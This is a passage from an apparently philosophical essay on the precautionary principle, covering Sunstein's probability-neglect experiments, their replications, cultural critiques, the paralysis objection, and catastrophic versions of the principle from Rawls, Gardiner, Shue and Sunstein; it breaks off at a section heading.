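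### The shock and arsenic experiments

Sunstein finds the clearest evidence in an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, reported in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked participants to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of either a brief, painful but harmless electric shock or a $20 penalty, and to state the most they would pay to avoid taking part. Each participant considered only one of the two outcomes, at a single probability of 1%, 99% or 100%. The median amount they would pay to avoid the penalty was $1 at 1% and $18 at 99%. To avoid the shock, it was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%.

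If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents on an expected-value calculation. People offered roughly seventy times that. Fear may not fully explain the gap. It is easy to multiply $20 by 1%, but a shock has no going price, and people who are unsure how to value something may name a moderate sum whatever the probability. Each person also saw only one probability, and Sunstein accepts that people judge small probabilities poorly when they have no others to compare them with.

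Sunstein's own experiment kept the type of harm constant. He randomly assigned 83 University of Chicago law students to four groups and asked them the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 1,000,000 for two groups and 1 in 100,000 for the other two. At each level of risk, one group also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and that it ate away at the internal organs. The students chose from seven amounts between $0 and "$800 or more".

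| Cancer risk removed | Plain description: mean payment (median) | Vivid description: mean payment (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 ($25) | $132.95 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) |

A tenfold increase in risk raised the mean payment by 173% with the plain description but by only 81% with the vivid one. Sunstein had predicted this pattern, but he acknowledges that the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The firm result is that students offered more to remove the larger risk, though only about twice as much on average. Expected utility theory predicts that an ordinary risk-averse person would pay more than ten times as much.

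The gap between the two descriptions also looks smaller in dollars than in percentages. The larger risk added $123 to the mean payment with the plain description and $108 with the vivid one. Much of the difference in percentages therefore comes from the vivid description's higher starting point. The range of allowed answers may also have contributed, because ten times the $133 that students offered for the smaller risk in the vivid condition would be $1,330, far above the highest amount they could choose.

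In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser later reported that payments to remove a vividly described arsenic risk did not vary with a tenfold difference in the risk. In the 2002 results, this is true of the medians but not the means, and Sunstein had warned then that the medians should be treated with caution because the students had so few amounts to choose from. The later article offers better support from another shock experiment, in which people demanded the same price to accept a 1% chance of a shock as a 100% chance.

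### How well the effect has held up

Firmer evidence supports the broader claim that people respond too weakly to differences between small probabilities, even when they feel little emotion. Sunstein cites a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, who found that people would pay the same average premium to insure against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. In another study he cites, people would pay only 20% more to reduce the risk of serious injury by three times as much.

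The evidence that emotion makes this worse is more mixed. Rottenstreich and Hsee also asked 40 people to imagine choosing between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. They expected the kiss to keep more of its appeal than the money when both were unlikely. When the chosen prize was certain, 35% preferred the kiss, and when the chance of getting it was 1%, 70% did. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the study with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*. They found that 51% preferred the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction.

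The failure is evidence against Rottenstreich and Hsee's theory of emotion and probability, which was meant to explain both the kiss and the shock results. It does not refute the shock result, which Klein and colleagues did not test, and Sunstein's argument is mainly about fear, while a kiss is something people hope for. FORRT, an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat any of the experiments in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. In *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* (2004), the same two psychologists argued that emotion also makes people less sensitive to amounts. According to FORRT's entry on that article, a 2021 replication had mixed results. It confirmed one small effect, in which monetary value influenced people's reactions to music books less than their reactions to cash.

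Later researchers have used a wider range of unpleasant outcomes and often found that people choose differently when money is not at stake, a difference they call the affect gap. Many of them ask people to choose between medicines, according to *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*. In *Money does not stink*, von Helversen, Coppin and Scheibehenne (2020) found that unpleasant smells changed people's risky choices. This work makes it likely that the type of outcome matters. It is weaker evidence that fear is the cause, because money is easier to count than a side effect or a bad smell, as well as less upsetting. For now, Sunstein can rely more safely on people's general insensitivity to small probabilities than on a special effect of fear.

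### From psychology to institutions

Sunstein thinks probability neglect helps to explain several episodes in American regulation. Reassuring figures did little to calm people about the waste dump at Love Canal in New York State or about Alar, a pesticide that campaigners linked to cancer in children. He also considers the response to the 2001 anthrax letters out of proportion to the danger. He concedes that he cannot prove this explanation rigorously, because interest groups and the availability heuristic also contributed.

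Sunstein argues that elected officials respond to voters, so when voters neglect probability, officials will tend to neglect it in making law. Campaigners on every side can exploit this by publicising the worst case. Governments then spend heavily on vivid but unlikely dangers and too little on serious but less striking ones. He therefore wants specialists to review proposed laws, legislatures to delegate more decisions to expert agencies, and agencies to compare the costs of a rule with its benefits. This comparison makes agencies consider probability, because they can't estimate the benefits of preventing a harm without estimating how likely it is.

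American courts had already moved in this direction. In 1980 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration argued that it could regulate a workplace chemical simply because the chemical caused cancer. The Supreme Court required it to show a significant risk, and suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer would not qualify while a one-in-a-thousand chance might. Another court later struck down a broad ban on asbestos, partly because banning asbestos pipe would have cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved.

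Sunstein thinks the public should sometimes prevail over experts. He counts fear itself as a harm, since it is unpleasant and can stop people from flying or opening their post. If information fails to remove a baseless fear but a cheap regulation would, he thinks the government should regulate. He also accepts that a democracy may override its specialists for the sake of its values, but holds that governments should respond to "people's reflective values, not to their blunders".

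Sunstein's own data show a weakness in his inference from probability neglect to cost-benefit analysis. Analysts often value a reduction in risk by asking people what they would pay for it. With the plain description, the students' answers imply that preventing one cancer is worth $71 million if each person's risk is 1 in 1,000,000, but $19 million if it is 1 in 100,000. An agency that used such answers would bring probability neglect back into the analysis meant to remove it. Analysts can avoid some of this by studying the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs, since Sunstein expects markets to dampen neglect, but they can learn little from wages about how people value avoiding a disaster on a scale nobody has experienced.

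### Unknown probabilities and distrusted ones

Sunstein accepts that neglecting a probability is a mistake only if a usable one exists. When nobody can assign probabilities, he considers it reasonable to follow maximin, and he allows that the anthrax letters may have been such a case. The shock and arsenic experiments don't show how people reason in that situation, because participants were always told the probability.

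This exception is narrower than it may seem, because scientists who can't give a single probability can often give a range, and Sunstein thinks even a range should constrain a decision. In the three-option example, safeguards do best at every value of p from 1% to 5%. If a society knows that p is in that range but forgoes the technology because the worst case is horrifying, it is ignoring what it knows about the probability.

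People may also hear a probability and not believe it. Suppose a woman who lives near a waste dump thinks there is a 5% chance that the officials have made a serious mistake, and that if they have, her risk of illness is 1 in 100. She would then put her overall risk at about 1 in 2,000 whether the officials tell her it is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, so she would react in almost the same way to both figures. An observer might accuse her of probability neglect, although she has considered the official figure and given it the little weight she thinks it deserves.

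Research by Peter Sandman and colleagues, which Sunstein cites, suggests that trust is only part of the explanation. They found that a probability alone may do little to calm people who are upset about a small risk, even when those people trust the source. Alarm fell considerably when a trusted, neutral source also compared the risk with familiar ones. So officials who want people to use a probability may need to earn their trust and then explain what the number means.

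### Small risks that people treat as zero

Sunstein grants that people often neglect probability in the opposite direction, by treating a risk below some threshold as zero. They pay little or nothing to insure against such a risk, but far more than the expected loss once a risk is above the threshold. In one study he cites, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, or two a day for about 55 years, that adds up to a 1% chance of death.

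A risk that one person can reasonably ignore may still be serious for a government. Sunstein gives the example of a 1-in-500,000 risk, which would be expected to kill 400 people in a population of 200 million. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore support new regulation, and Sunstein wants reviewers to prompt rules that would do a lot of good as well as block wasteful ones. He also recommends that governments use frightening images to draw attention to serious risks such as smoking. He thinks this is legitimate in a democracy because voters can punish leaders who manipulate them.

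Probability neglect can therefore make a society too careless about a catastrophic technology as easily as too cautious. People who can picture the disaster may demand protection whatever the sacrifice, while people who can't may treat a 1% chance as zero. Dupuy complained that people fail to believe in catastrophes they have good reason to expect. Where he is right, a vivid warning may bring their reactions closer to what the probabilities justify.

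### Fear as an expression of values

The law professor Dan Kahan and the psychologist Paul Slovic object that fear can reflect people's values as well as their mistakes. In *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan called Sunstein's account the "irrational weigher model", because it depicts the public as trying to weigh risks and doing it badly. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argued that people judge a risk largely by how the activity fits their idea of a good society. People who admire private enterprise and established authority tend to think industry is safe, while egalitarians who distrust both tend to think it is dangerous.

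Kahan and other colleagues later tested this kind of influence by giving people a table of made-up results and asking what it showed. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When it was about gun control and crime, skill with numbers helped a great deal if the correct answer suited their politics but very little if it didn't. If carelessness were the only problem, the more skilled people should have done better in both cases.

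Sunstein answered that cultural influence is one of the ways bounded rationality works, not an alternative to it. He uses "bounded rationality" to mean the limits on human reasoning that lead to errors. People adopt factual beliefs from those around them and let their moral commitments affect how they see the evidence. In his view, a false belief about a risk is still false when a whole community shares it. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, replied that worldviews also shape experts' judgments, and that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular fears as failures of reasoning.

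Each side seems right about a different part of the problem. How likely a reactor is to melt down is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. But a low probability of meltdown doesn't settle whether it is fair to build the reactor beside a poor town that voted against it, which is a question of value. Many public fears combine the two. Sandman and colleagues found that people felt more threatened by nuclear waste than by radon, a gas that seeps naturally from the ground, even when the risk was identical. They may have reasonably objected to companies imposing dangers on other people. But people facing the nuclear waste also reacted the same way to a risk of 1 in 100,000 as to one of 1 in 1,000,000, and an objection about fairness doesn't explain why they would disregard a tenfold difference in risk.

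The cultural reply weakens Sunstein's remedy more than his diagnosis. If people reason hard to defend beliefs that suit them, better information and more time to think may leave them further apart. Experts' judgment needs checks too, and an agency that reports only a total of costs and benefits can hide the values used to calculate it. Kahan and colleagues suggest that hiding these values may be the best defence of Sunstein's programme, because technical language keeps the law out of a bitter conflict between ways of life. This defence is awkward because the citizens who lose that conflict may be unaware of it.

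### How far the charge applies to Jonas

Jonas's heuristics of fear, the method of imagining a loss to find out what one values, is not itself probability neglect, because it involves no judgment about how likely the loss is. But it can lead to probability neglect when someone who has used it chooses a policy, since the imagined loss may still be vivid enough to make them overlook its probability. They would do well to treat the method as one stage of the decision and estimate the probability separately, perhaps with the help of people who have not just been imagining the worst.

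Jonas's rule of giving priority to the bad prognosis is more open to the charge. Once a prediction of extinction is well grounded, the rule treats a 1% chance the same as a 99% chance, which is close to Sunstein's own example of neglect. However, Sunstein's experiments concern people who overlook probability because they are upset, while Jonas sets it aside because he thinks no one may gamble with the existence of humanity. Evidence about frightened people can't refute that moral argument, but it may explain why some readers find the argument more convincing than they should.

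Sunstein also cites an experiment in which the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave people two conflicting estimates of a risk, one from industry and one from government. People gave more weight to the higher estimate, whichever source it came from, and Viscusi called this an irrational asymmetry. Jonas's rule would be open to the same criticism if it told people to believe the gloomier of two equally good forecasts. It is easier to defend as a rule about how to act, which is how Rendall defends it.

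Jonas thought that technology had outrun people's ability to predict its effects, so he could also use Sunstein's exception for unknown probabilities. But this defence is harder to make because he also required threats to be well grounded, and the evidence for a well-grounded threat, such as a known mechanism or a record of near misses, usually also gives some idea of its probability. If a government had good evidence that one course carried a 1% chance of extinction and the only alternative carried a 40% chance, it would have to use those figures to choose between them.

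## The objection that precaution forbids every option

A rule that only tells a government to avoid any chance of disaster doesn't help it choose between two courses when each carries some chance of disaster. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argues that governments usually face such choices, and that a strong precautionary principle therefore forbids every option they have, including doing nothing. This objection doesn't depend on his charge of probability neglect, so it would hold even if everyone thought calmly about risk.

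### Risks on every side

Sunstein directs the objection at a principle that requires regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. He adds a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility, so that one person's wild warning doesn't count. His argument runs as follows:

1. The strong principle tells a society to avoid any step that plausibly risks harm to health, safety or the environment.
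2. Leaving a risky activity alone is such a step.
3. Restricting the activity is also such a step, because restrictions create risks of their own.
4. A partial restriction carries some of the risks of both.
5. The principle therefore tells the society to avoid every option.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Precautions can cause deaths by keeping a useful product from people who need it, by driving them to a more dangerous substitute, or by making a society poorer and so less healthy. The strong principle requires action even on speculative evidence, so Sunstein only needs reasonable people to believe that a precaution might cause deaths. He doesn't have to show that it will in a particular case.

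In the three-option example, forgoing the technology had a payoff of 0 whether the technology was safe or dangerous, which made that option look free of risk. If Sunstein is right, few real options are free of risk. A society that gives up a technology still faces disease, shortages and war, and may face them with worse tools.

A defender might answer that the principle applies only to risky activities, and that making a law does not count as one. Some philosophers support this reading by saying that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good. Steel replies that regulating is itself an action. If a regulation makes people ill, the government has caused harm, whereas its aim in regulating was to do good by protecting the public. So the distinction, if it matters here, counts against regulation. It may still help a company deciding whether to release a product, because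 holding the product back is refraining from acting.

### Why the principle still seems to give guidance

Sunstein says the strong principle leads "in no directions at all", so its popularity needs explaining. He grants that some people, such as European farmers who want to keep out American competitors, invoke it strategically. But he thinks most people feel guided by it because they notice only some of the risks.

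One cause is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss much more than one likes an equal gain. People measure a new technology against the present, so any harm it does feels like a loss, while a disease it would have cured feels only like a missed gain. Many people also believe that nature is benign, so they expect danger to come mainly from human intervention. Because of the availability heuristic, people notice hazards that come to mind easily and overlook others. They worry far more about air travel than about heat waves, although heat waves can be a serious danger. Sunstein gives the largest role to what he calls system neglect, in which people concentrate on one problem and overlook how solving it affects the rest of society.

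This is a plausible account of why people overlook the risks of regulation, but some of what it treats as bias may be reasonable. A society knows more about its present condition than about a new technology, and it has long survived the familiar dangers. That is some reason to think that an unprecedented technology could do worse, even if nature isn't assumed to be kind. The reason is weaker when the present condition is changing, as it is with a warming climate.

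Defenders can also use psychology to support the principle. Officials may neglect distant dangers, and many people are too optimistic about risks to themselves, so a principle that leans towards caution might correct for both. Sunstein accepts that this is plausible in some settings, but objects that health and environmental interests are often on both sides, and that officials may overlook the people who would benefit from a technology as easily as those it endangers. The correction therefore helps only if someone has found out which side officials are neglecting.

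### Manson's catastrophe principle

One response to Sunstein is to reserve precaution for catastrophes, since most side effects of regulation are much less serious. Neil Manson's argument shows that this restriction is not enough on its own. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that Manson examined a version of the principle that he called the catastrophe principle. It requires a precaution whenever it is epistemically possible that an activity will cause a catastrophe, meaning that nothing anyone knows rules the catastrophe out.

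Manson objects that it is always epistemically possible for the precaution to cause a catastrophe too. This argument has the same form as the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Unlike Sunstein's argument, it doesn't depend on any evidence that regulation is risky, because the catastrophe principle doesn't require evidence.

The three-option example can show the effect on maximin. Suppose there is a third possibility, in which the technology is safe and a pandemic arrives that only this technology could have stopped.

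| Option | Safe, no pandemic | Dangerous | Safe, pandemic arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | +100 | −10,000 | +100 |
| Deploy with safeguards | +80 | −1,000 | +80 |
| Forgo | 0 | 0 | −10,000 |

Maximin previously selected forgoing because its worst outcome was 0. Forgoing and deploying now share a worst outcome of −10,000, so maximin selects safeguards, whose worst outcome is −1,000. But Manson's reasoning also applies to safeguards, which might fail completely or delay the technology until the pandemic is over. If that bare possibility puts −10,000 in the safeguards row, all three options tie. Maximin then permits all of them and the catastrophe principle forbids all of them, so the society cannot use either rule to choose.

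The tie is also fragile. When bare possibilities count, anyone can break it by imagining a slightly worse outcome for one of the options. A pandemic with a loss of 10,001 would make deployment the maximin choice over forgoing, until someone imagined a slightly worse accident and reversed the ranking.

Expected-value reasoning does not have this problem. If the pandemic case has probability q, forgoing the technology has an expected value of −10,000q, and the expected values of the other two options are unchanged. Safeguards and forgoing have the same expected value when p = (80 + 10,000q)/1,080. This break-even value of p is 7.4% if q is zero, as in the original example, about 8.3% if q is 0.1%, and 16.7% if q is 1%. If q is one in a billion, it is almost exactly 7.4%. However, the society must now estimate q as well as p, and q may be no easier to estimate.

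Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, studied maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle and found similar limits. He concluded that people must apply precaution symmetrically, counting the possible harms of a precaution in the same way as the harms it is meant to prevent. They also need a standard for excluding far-fetched scenarios, but Hansson found it difficult to draw the line in a principled way. Finally, they must be able to compare outcomes well enough to identify the worst one. This may be hard if one option risks many deaths and another risks a dictatorship.

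### Requiring some evidence

Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, think that critics have misread the principle. They found no authoritative version that requires precautions when there is no particular evidence of a hazard. They illustrate the misreading with an imaginary food colouring, R&D Orange No. 17, that has a one in ten billion billion chance of giving someone cancer over a lifetime. A principle that banned it would be absurd, but advocates can avoid this result by stating how much evidence of a hazard they require.

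Advocates can state the requirement in words, such as "strong scientific evidence", or they can adopt a *de minimis* rule, which ignores any risk whose probability is below a small threshold. Sandin and colleagues point out that a *de minimis* rule needs less information than expected utility. Officials only have to judge whether the probability is below the threshold.

Suppose officials disregard outcomes with a probability below one in a million and judge the pandemic case less likely than that. They can then delete the last column of the table, and maximin selects forgoing again. This is a good answer to Manson, whose argument relies on possibilities that nobody has any reason to believe in, but it does not fully answer Sunstein. As Steel observes, the harms of a precaution may pass the same threshold, in which case the principle again recommends both for and against the precaution.

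Some versions require a causal mechanism instead of a probability. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes one from Steel's book, under which people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could lead to a catastrophe. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner similarly limits maximin to realistic threats. These tests are useful when nobody can estimate a probability, and they exclude merely conceivable catastrophes.

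But a plausible mechanism is easy to describe. An economist could explain how a ban might cause a recession, how the recession might bring an aggressive government to power, and how that government might start a nuclear war. Each step has happened or nearly happened somewhere, yet the whole chain may be very unlikely. If each of ten steps has an even chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about one in a thousand.

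A mechanism test can also miss real dangers. Boyer-Kassem cites the researchers Stirling and Gee, who point to damage to the ozone layer and the spread of mad cow disease to humans as harms that surprised people. A society that always waited for a plausible mechanism would have taken no precautions against them. So although a known mechanism is a good reason to take a threat seriously, the lack of one is not enough to dismiss it.

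### Applying the principle to the precaution

Critics sometimes describe Sunstein's result as a paradox of precaution, because the precautionary principle forbids the same measure it requires. Sandin and colleagues blame this on narrow framing. Officials who maximise expected utility can also go wrong if they leave out part of the problem, for example by considering a pesticide's effects on crops but not on nutrition and health. They argue that decision-makers should frame the decision more widely and apply the principle to the precautions themselves.

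They are right that every rule needs a wide frame, but a wide frame doesn't help every rule equally. Someone calculating expected value can add the newly noticed harms to the sum and still get an answer, while someone following Sunstein's strong principle now has a reason to forbid each option. Steel makes this point when he says the contradiction arises within a single framing of the decision.

Sandin later offered a different defence, that the context determines which danger matters. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, even though heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Steel finds no justification for ignoring plausible and serious harms in a decision. Steel seems right, at least about a hospital setting a policy for all its patients, since the policy will affect resistance even if one prescription hardly does.

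### Consistency and efficiency

Steel thinks the solution is proportionality, the idea that the strength of a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. Others had said this, but too vaguely to answer the objection. Steel divides proportionality into two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means that, among consistent precautions, people should prefer the less costly.

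Suppose a society restricts any option if there is some scientific evidence that it could lead to a loss of 10,000. If there is such evidence for both the accident and the pandemic, the principle counts against both deploying the technology and forgoing it, so forgoing it fails the consistency requirement. Safeguards pass because their worst outcome is −1,000. If there is no such evidence for the pandemic, forgoing the technology and using safeguards are both consistent. Safeguards are then more efficient, because they give up 20 units of benefit if the technology is safe, while forgoing it gives up 100.

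This removes the paralysis, because the principle can no longer recommend both a precaution and its opposite. Sometimes it will recommend nothing. Steel accepts this, and says that if no version of the principle could consistently recommend the 2003 invasion of Iraq, precaution could not justify it. When one version fails, he allows people to try another with a different standard of evidence or harm, but says they should avoid versions that let scientific uncertainty become a reason for doing nothing.

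A threat either meets the standard of evidence or doesn't, so two threats can count equally even if one is much more likely. Suppose p is 20%, q is 1%, and both threats meet the standard. Forgoing the technology has the higher expected value, −100 compared with −136 for safeguards, but it fails the consistency requirement. Officials could get a different result by raising the standard until the pandemic no longer counts and extending the harm condition to losses of 1,000. But they would need a reason for these changes, and the obvious one is that the accident is twenty times as likely as the pandemic. Steel's requirements prevent contradictions, but choosing a sensible version of the principle may still require rough judgments of probability.

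Even a principle that doesn't contradict itself may conflict with other standards of rational choice. Martin Peterson, who had helped to write the 2002 defence with Sandin, argued in 2006 that this was so. Boyer-Kassem explains that Peterson began with a weak precautionary rule. If two options could each lead to an equally bad "fatal" outcome, and the chance is not negligible, people should prefer the option that is sufficiently less likely to do so. Peterson proved that this rule is inconsistent with the following three conditions taken together:

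- People can rank all their options in a complete and consistent order.
- They never prefer one option to another that does at least as well in every state of the world.
- If an ordinary outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

Boyer-Kassem rejects the last condition. Advocates of precaution think fatal outcomes are different in kind from ordinary ones, so they have no reason to accept an exact rate of exchange between the two. He also notes that Peterson assumes people can list every possible outcome, so the proof doesn't cover cases of ignorance. These replies block the proof, but if advocates refuse any rate of exchange, no benefit could justify even a small but noticeable increase in the risk of a fatal outcome, which is the difficulty Jonas faced.

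### What clearer definitions can repair

Some of the trouble might come from careless wording. Turner and Hartzell test this by rewriting the Wingspread Statement, which calls for precautionary measures without specifying who must take them. They assign the duty to whoever carries out or contributes to the risky activity. This helps but leaves open whether someone who buys unlabelled genetically modified food is contributing. The statement also covers both human health and the environment, and protecting one can conflict with protecting the other. Its supporters could decide which comes first. They could also distinguish between abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, limiting the harm and repairing it afterwards. In the three-option example, forgoing is abstention, while safeguards limit the harm.

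Other gaps are harder to fill. One is how much evidence of harm a threat requires. If the slightest sign is enough, every risky activity qualifies, but if the evidence must be strong, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. Some further measure could nearly always reduce the risk a little more, so the principle also needs a limit on how much precaution it demands. Adding the word "cost-effective" supplies one, but officials then have to do the kind of cost-benefit analysis that many advocates wanted to avoid. Turner and Hartzell suspect that the principle is plausible only because it is vague. They allow that vagueness may be useful in a slogan that unites people with similar concerns, but not in a rule for making decisions.

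Sandin and colleagues are more hopeful. They say that other decision rules are vague too, and that courts and officials have made them more definite through use. They admit that the precautionary principle has been clarified less in this way, but they think time and effort can fix that.

Turner and Hartzell also argue that the less evidence a principle requires before people act, the less they will know about which measures would work. This is often true, but some measures work against many dangers at once. A well-sealed laboratory keeps a dangerous microbe in whether or not anyone knows it is dangerous. Deciding how much to spend on the seal is harder, because that depends on how likely the microbe is to be dangerous and how much harm it could do.

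## Catastrophic versions of the precautionary principle

Manson's catastrophe principle failed because it applied to every conceivable catastrophe, however much a precaution would require people to give up. Several philosophers, and Sunstein himself, have proposed versions meant to avoid these faults. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) gives the general form: when the probabilities are unknown, nobody may risk a realistically possible catastrophe that people can avoid by giving up relatively little. The versions differ in when they apply and in how much they require people to give up.

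### Rawls's conditions for maximin

Most of these versions descend from a passage in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society before any of them knows what position they will occupy in it. They can pick his own principles, under which even the worst position is tolerable, or a utilitarian principle, under which the worst position might be unbearable. They can't reverse the choice later. Rawls thinks they should follow maximin, although he calls it an unusual rule and denies that it suits choices in general. He names three features of a situation that make it reasonable:

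1. The choosers can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or have very little confidence in any they could assign.
2. They care very little for what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that the choosers could hardly accept.

If the choosers knew the probabilities, they would be ignoring useful information by using maximin. If they cared a great deal about further gains, they could lose something important to them, and if the worst outcomes of the rejected options were merely disappointing, maximin would protect them from very little. Rawls says that the case for maximin is clearest when a situation has all of the features to the highest degree.

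The three-option example might meet these conditions. Nobody can give a value for p, and a loss of 10,000 may be one the society could hardly accept. Forgoing the technology guarantees a payoff of 0, so the case for maximin depends on how much the society cares about the 100 units it could gain by deploying. It may care very little if those units represent slightly better entertainment for people who are already comfortable. But if they represent a cure for malaria, it will care a lot, and Rawls's argument no longer supports maximin.

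### Gardiner's core principle

Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a principle for environmental policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Under his Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, people should follow maximin and take precautions against the worst case whenever the three conditions hold. In his example, you choose between two options without knowing the chances of any outcome. Under option A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. Under option B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B, and most people would probably agree, because an extra $50 matters little compared with being shot.

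The example stops working if one of the conditions fails. Sunstein supposes that A has a 99.99999% chance of paying $100 and that B has the same chance of ending in a slap. A may then be the better choice, since its risk of death is only one in ten million. The second condition fails if your child will die without a drug that costs $100, and you might then reasonably choose A even with no idea of the chances.

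Gardiner adds a fourth condition, that the outcomes must be realistic. Without it, someone could imagine that whoever delivers the slap also has a gun, and maximin would no longer favour B.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gardiner also uses insurance as an everyday example of his principle. Insurance fits the second and third conditions well, because the premium is small and an uninsured loss can be ruinous. It fits the first less well, because insurers can usually estimate how often houses burn down, and people would still buy cover if they knew the figure. Ordinary risk aversion explains their choice without appeal to unknown probabilities.

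Gardiner claims that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases of precaution, including the environmental ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better. These practices are too varied to rank as weaker or stronger, whereas Gardiner places his principle in the middle of such a scale. The objection is a good reason not to treat the core principle as the whole of precaution. A ship's captain who slows down in fog is being cautious, but she isn't following maximin, which would have kept her in port. However, the objection doesn't show that the principle gives bad advice where its conditions hold.

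Gardiner's main application is climate change. The climate system is so complex that nobody can reliably estimate the size, timing and distribution of the damage, which may be catastrophic. Stabilising emissions would be expensive, but he considers the cost manageable for the world economy, especially next to the possible cost of warming. He also thought that genetically modified crops were a good case for the principle. Jon Elster had made a similar argument about nuclear power in 1983, saying that when people don't know the probabilities and their options have equally good best outcomes, they should act as if the worst will happen. Sunstein remarks that the crop and nuclear examples now look badly out of date. This suggests that people easily misjudge which threats qualify, though it doesn't refute the principle.

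Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, considers whether climate scientists have usable probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assigns probabilities to many of its projections, mostly based on expert judgment. People who trust these figures have a strong case for action on ordinary grounds, since many of the probabilities are high and the damage is substantial. People who distrust them face genuine uncertainty, so his principle applies. This is a good answer to anyone who cites uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, but it doesn't establish how much to do. Someone weighing probabilities will stop cutting emissions when further cuts cost more than they are expected to save, while someone following maximin may go well beyond that point.

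### Threats that are already building up

Gardiner's demand for realistic threats leaves a lot to judgment. The philosopher Henry Shue has proposed a more definite test. A catastrophe has what he calls "threshold likelihood" when scientists understand well the mechanism that would cause it and the conditions for that mechanism are accumulating. He argues that people should then act to prevent the catastrophe even if they can't calculate its probability, provided that the cost is not excessive. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols built this test into her Catastrophic Precautionary Principle, which *A Climate of Risk* (2017) presents along with a framework for making decisions.

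Shue applies the test to the Totten Glacier in Antarctica, whose melting could raise sea levels by about three metres. Scientists know how warm ocean water melts an ice shelf from below, and they have found physical evidence that this is happening to the shelf that holds the glacier back. Shue therefore thinks governments don't need to know the probability of irreversible melting before they act. He thinks it would be reckless to keep emitting carbon in the hope that some future technology will remove enough of it from the air in time.

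This test is much stricter than asking only for a plausible mechanism, because it requires the conditions to be accumulating. The imagined chain from a ban to a nuclear war doesn't have threshold likelihood unless its conditions are developing. But some catastrophes may come without this warning. If a laboratory plans to create a dangerous microbe, the conditions for its escape may not exist until the microbe does, and by then the best time for precaution has passed.

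Shue's limit on sacrifice is also looser than Rawls's second condition. A precaution can take away things people care about a great deal without being excessive, so Shue's view could require sacrifices where Gardiner's principle doesn't apply.

### The critic's own principle

Sunstein (2006) argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that when catastrophic outcomes are possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He had called a similar idea the Anti-Catastrophe Principle in his book *Laws of Fear*, and he has a separate principle for irreversible harm.

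He gives three grounds for it: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, politicians may put off precautions that have immediate costs and distant benefits, and risk differs from uncertainty. The first two grounds are compatible with expected-value reasoning, since they only explain why people do it badly. In the three-option example, a 1% chance of losing 10,000 is enough to wipe out the expected benefit of unprotected deployment. A society that dismisses 1% as negligible and deploys anyway makes an expected-value mistake that a habit of precaution would help correct. Only the third ground, uncertainty, could justify a precaution whose expected value nobody can calculate.

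Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, count Sunstein among the principle's radical critics and say that he has recently accepted a role for it, citing a 2021 book. But he had already accepted one in his 2006 article. The principle he called paralyzing is one that any plausible risk to health or the environment can trigger, and a person can consistently reject it while accepting one that only catastrophes trigger.

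| Version | Trigger | Remedy and its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gardiner | A realistic threat of an unacceptable outcome, with no reliable probabilities | Follow maximin, if people care little for the gains they give up |
| Hartzell-Nichols, following Shue | A catastrophe whose mechanism is well understood and whose conditions are accumulating | Prevent the catastrophe, if the cost is not excessive |
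| Sunstein | A possible catastrophe, whether or not anyone can assign it a probability | Take precautions against the worst case, depending on what they cost |

In *Maximin*, an article for the Yale Journal on Regulation, Sunstein calls maximin generally a bad idea for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being. He allows exceptions, including one for worst cases that are very bad and not improbable, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend the same precaution in those cases.

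### Four objections to maximin under uncertainty

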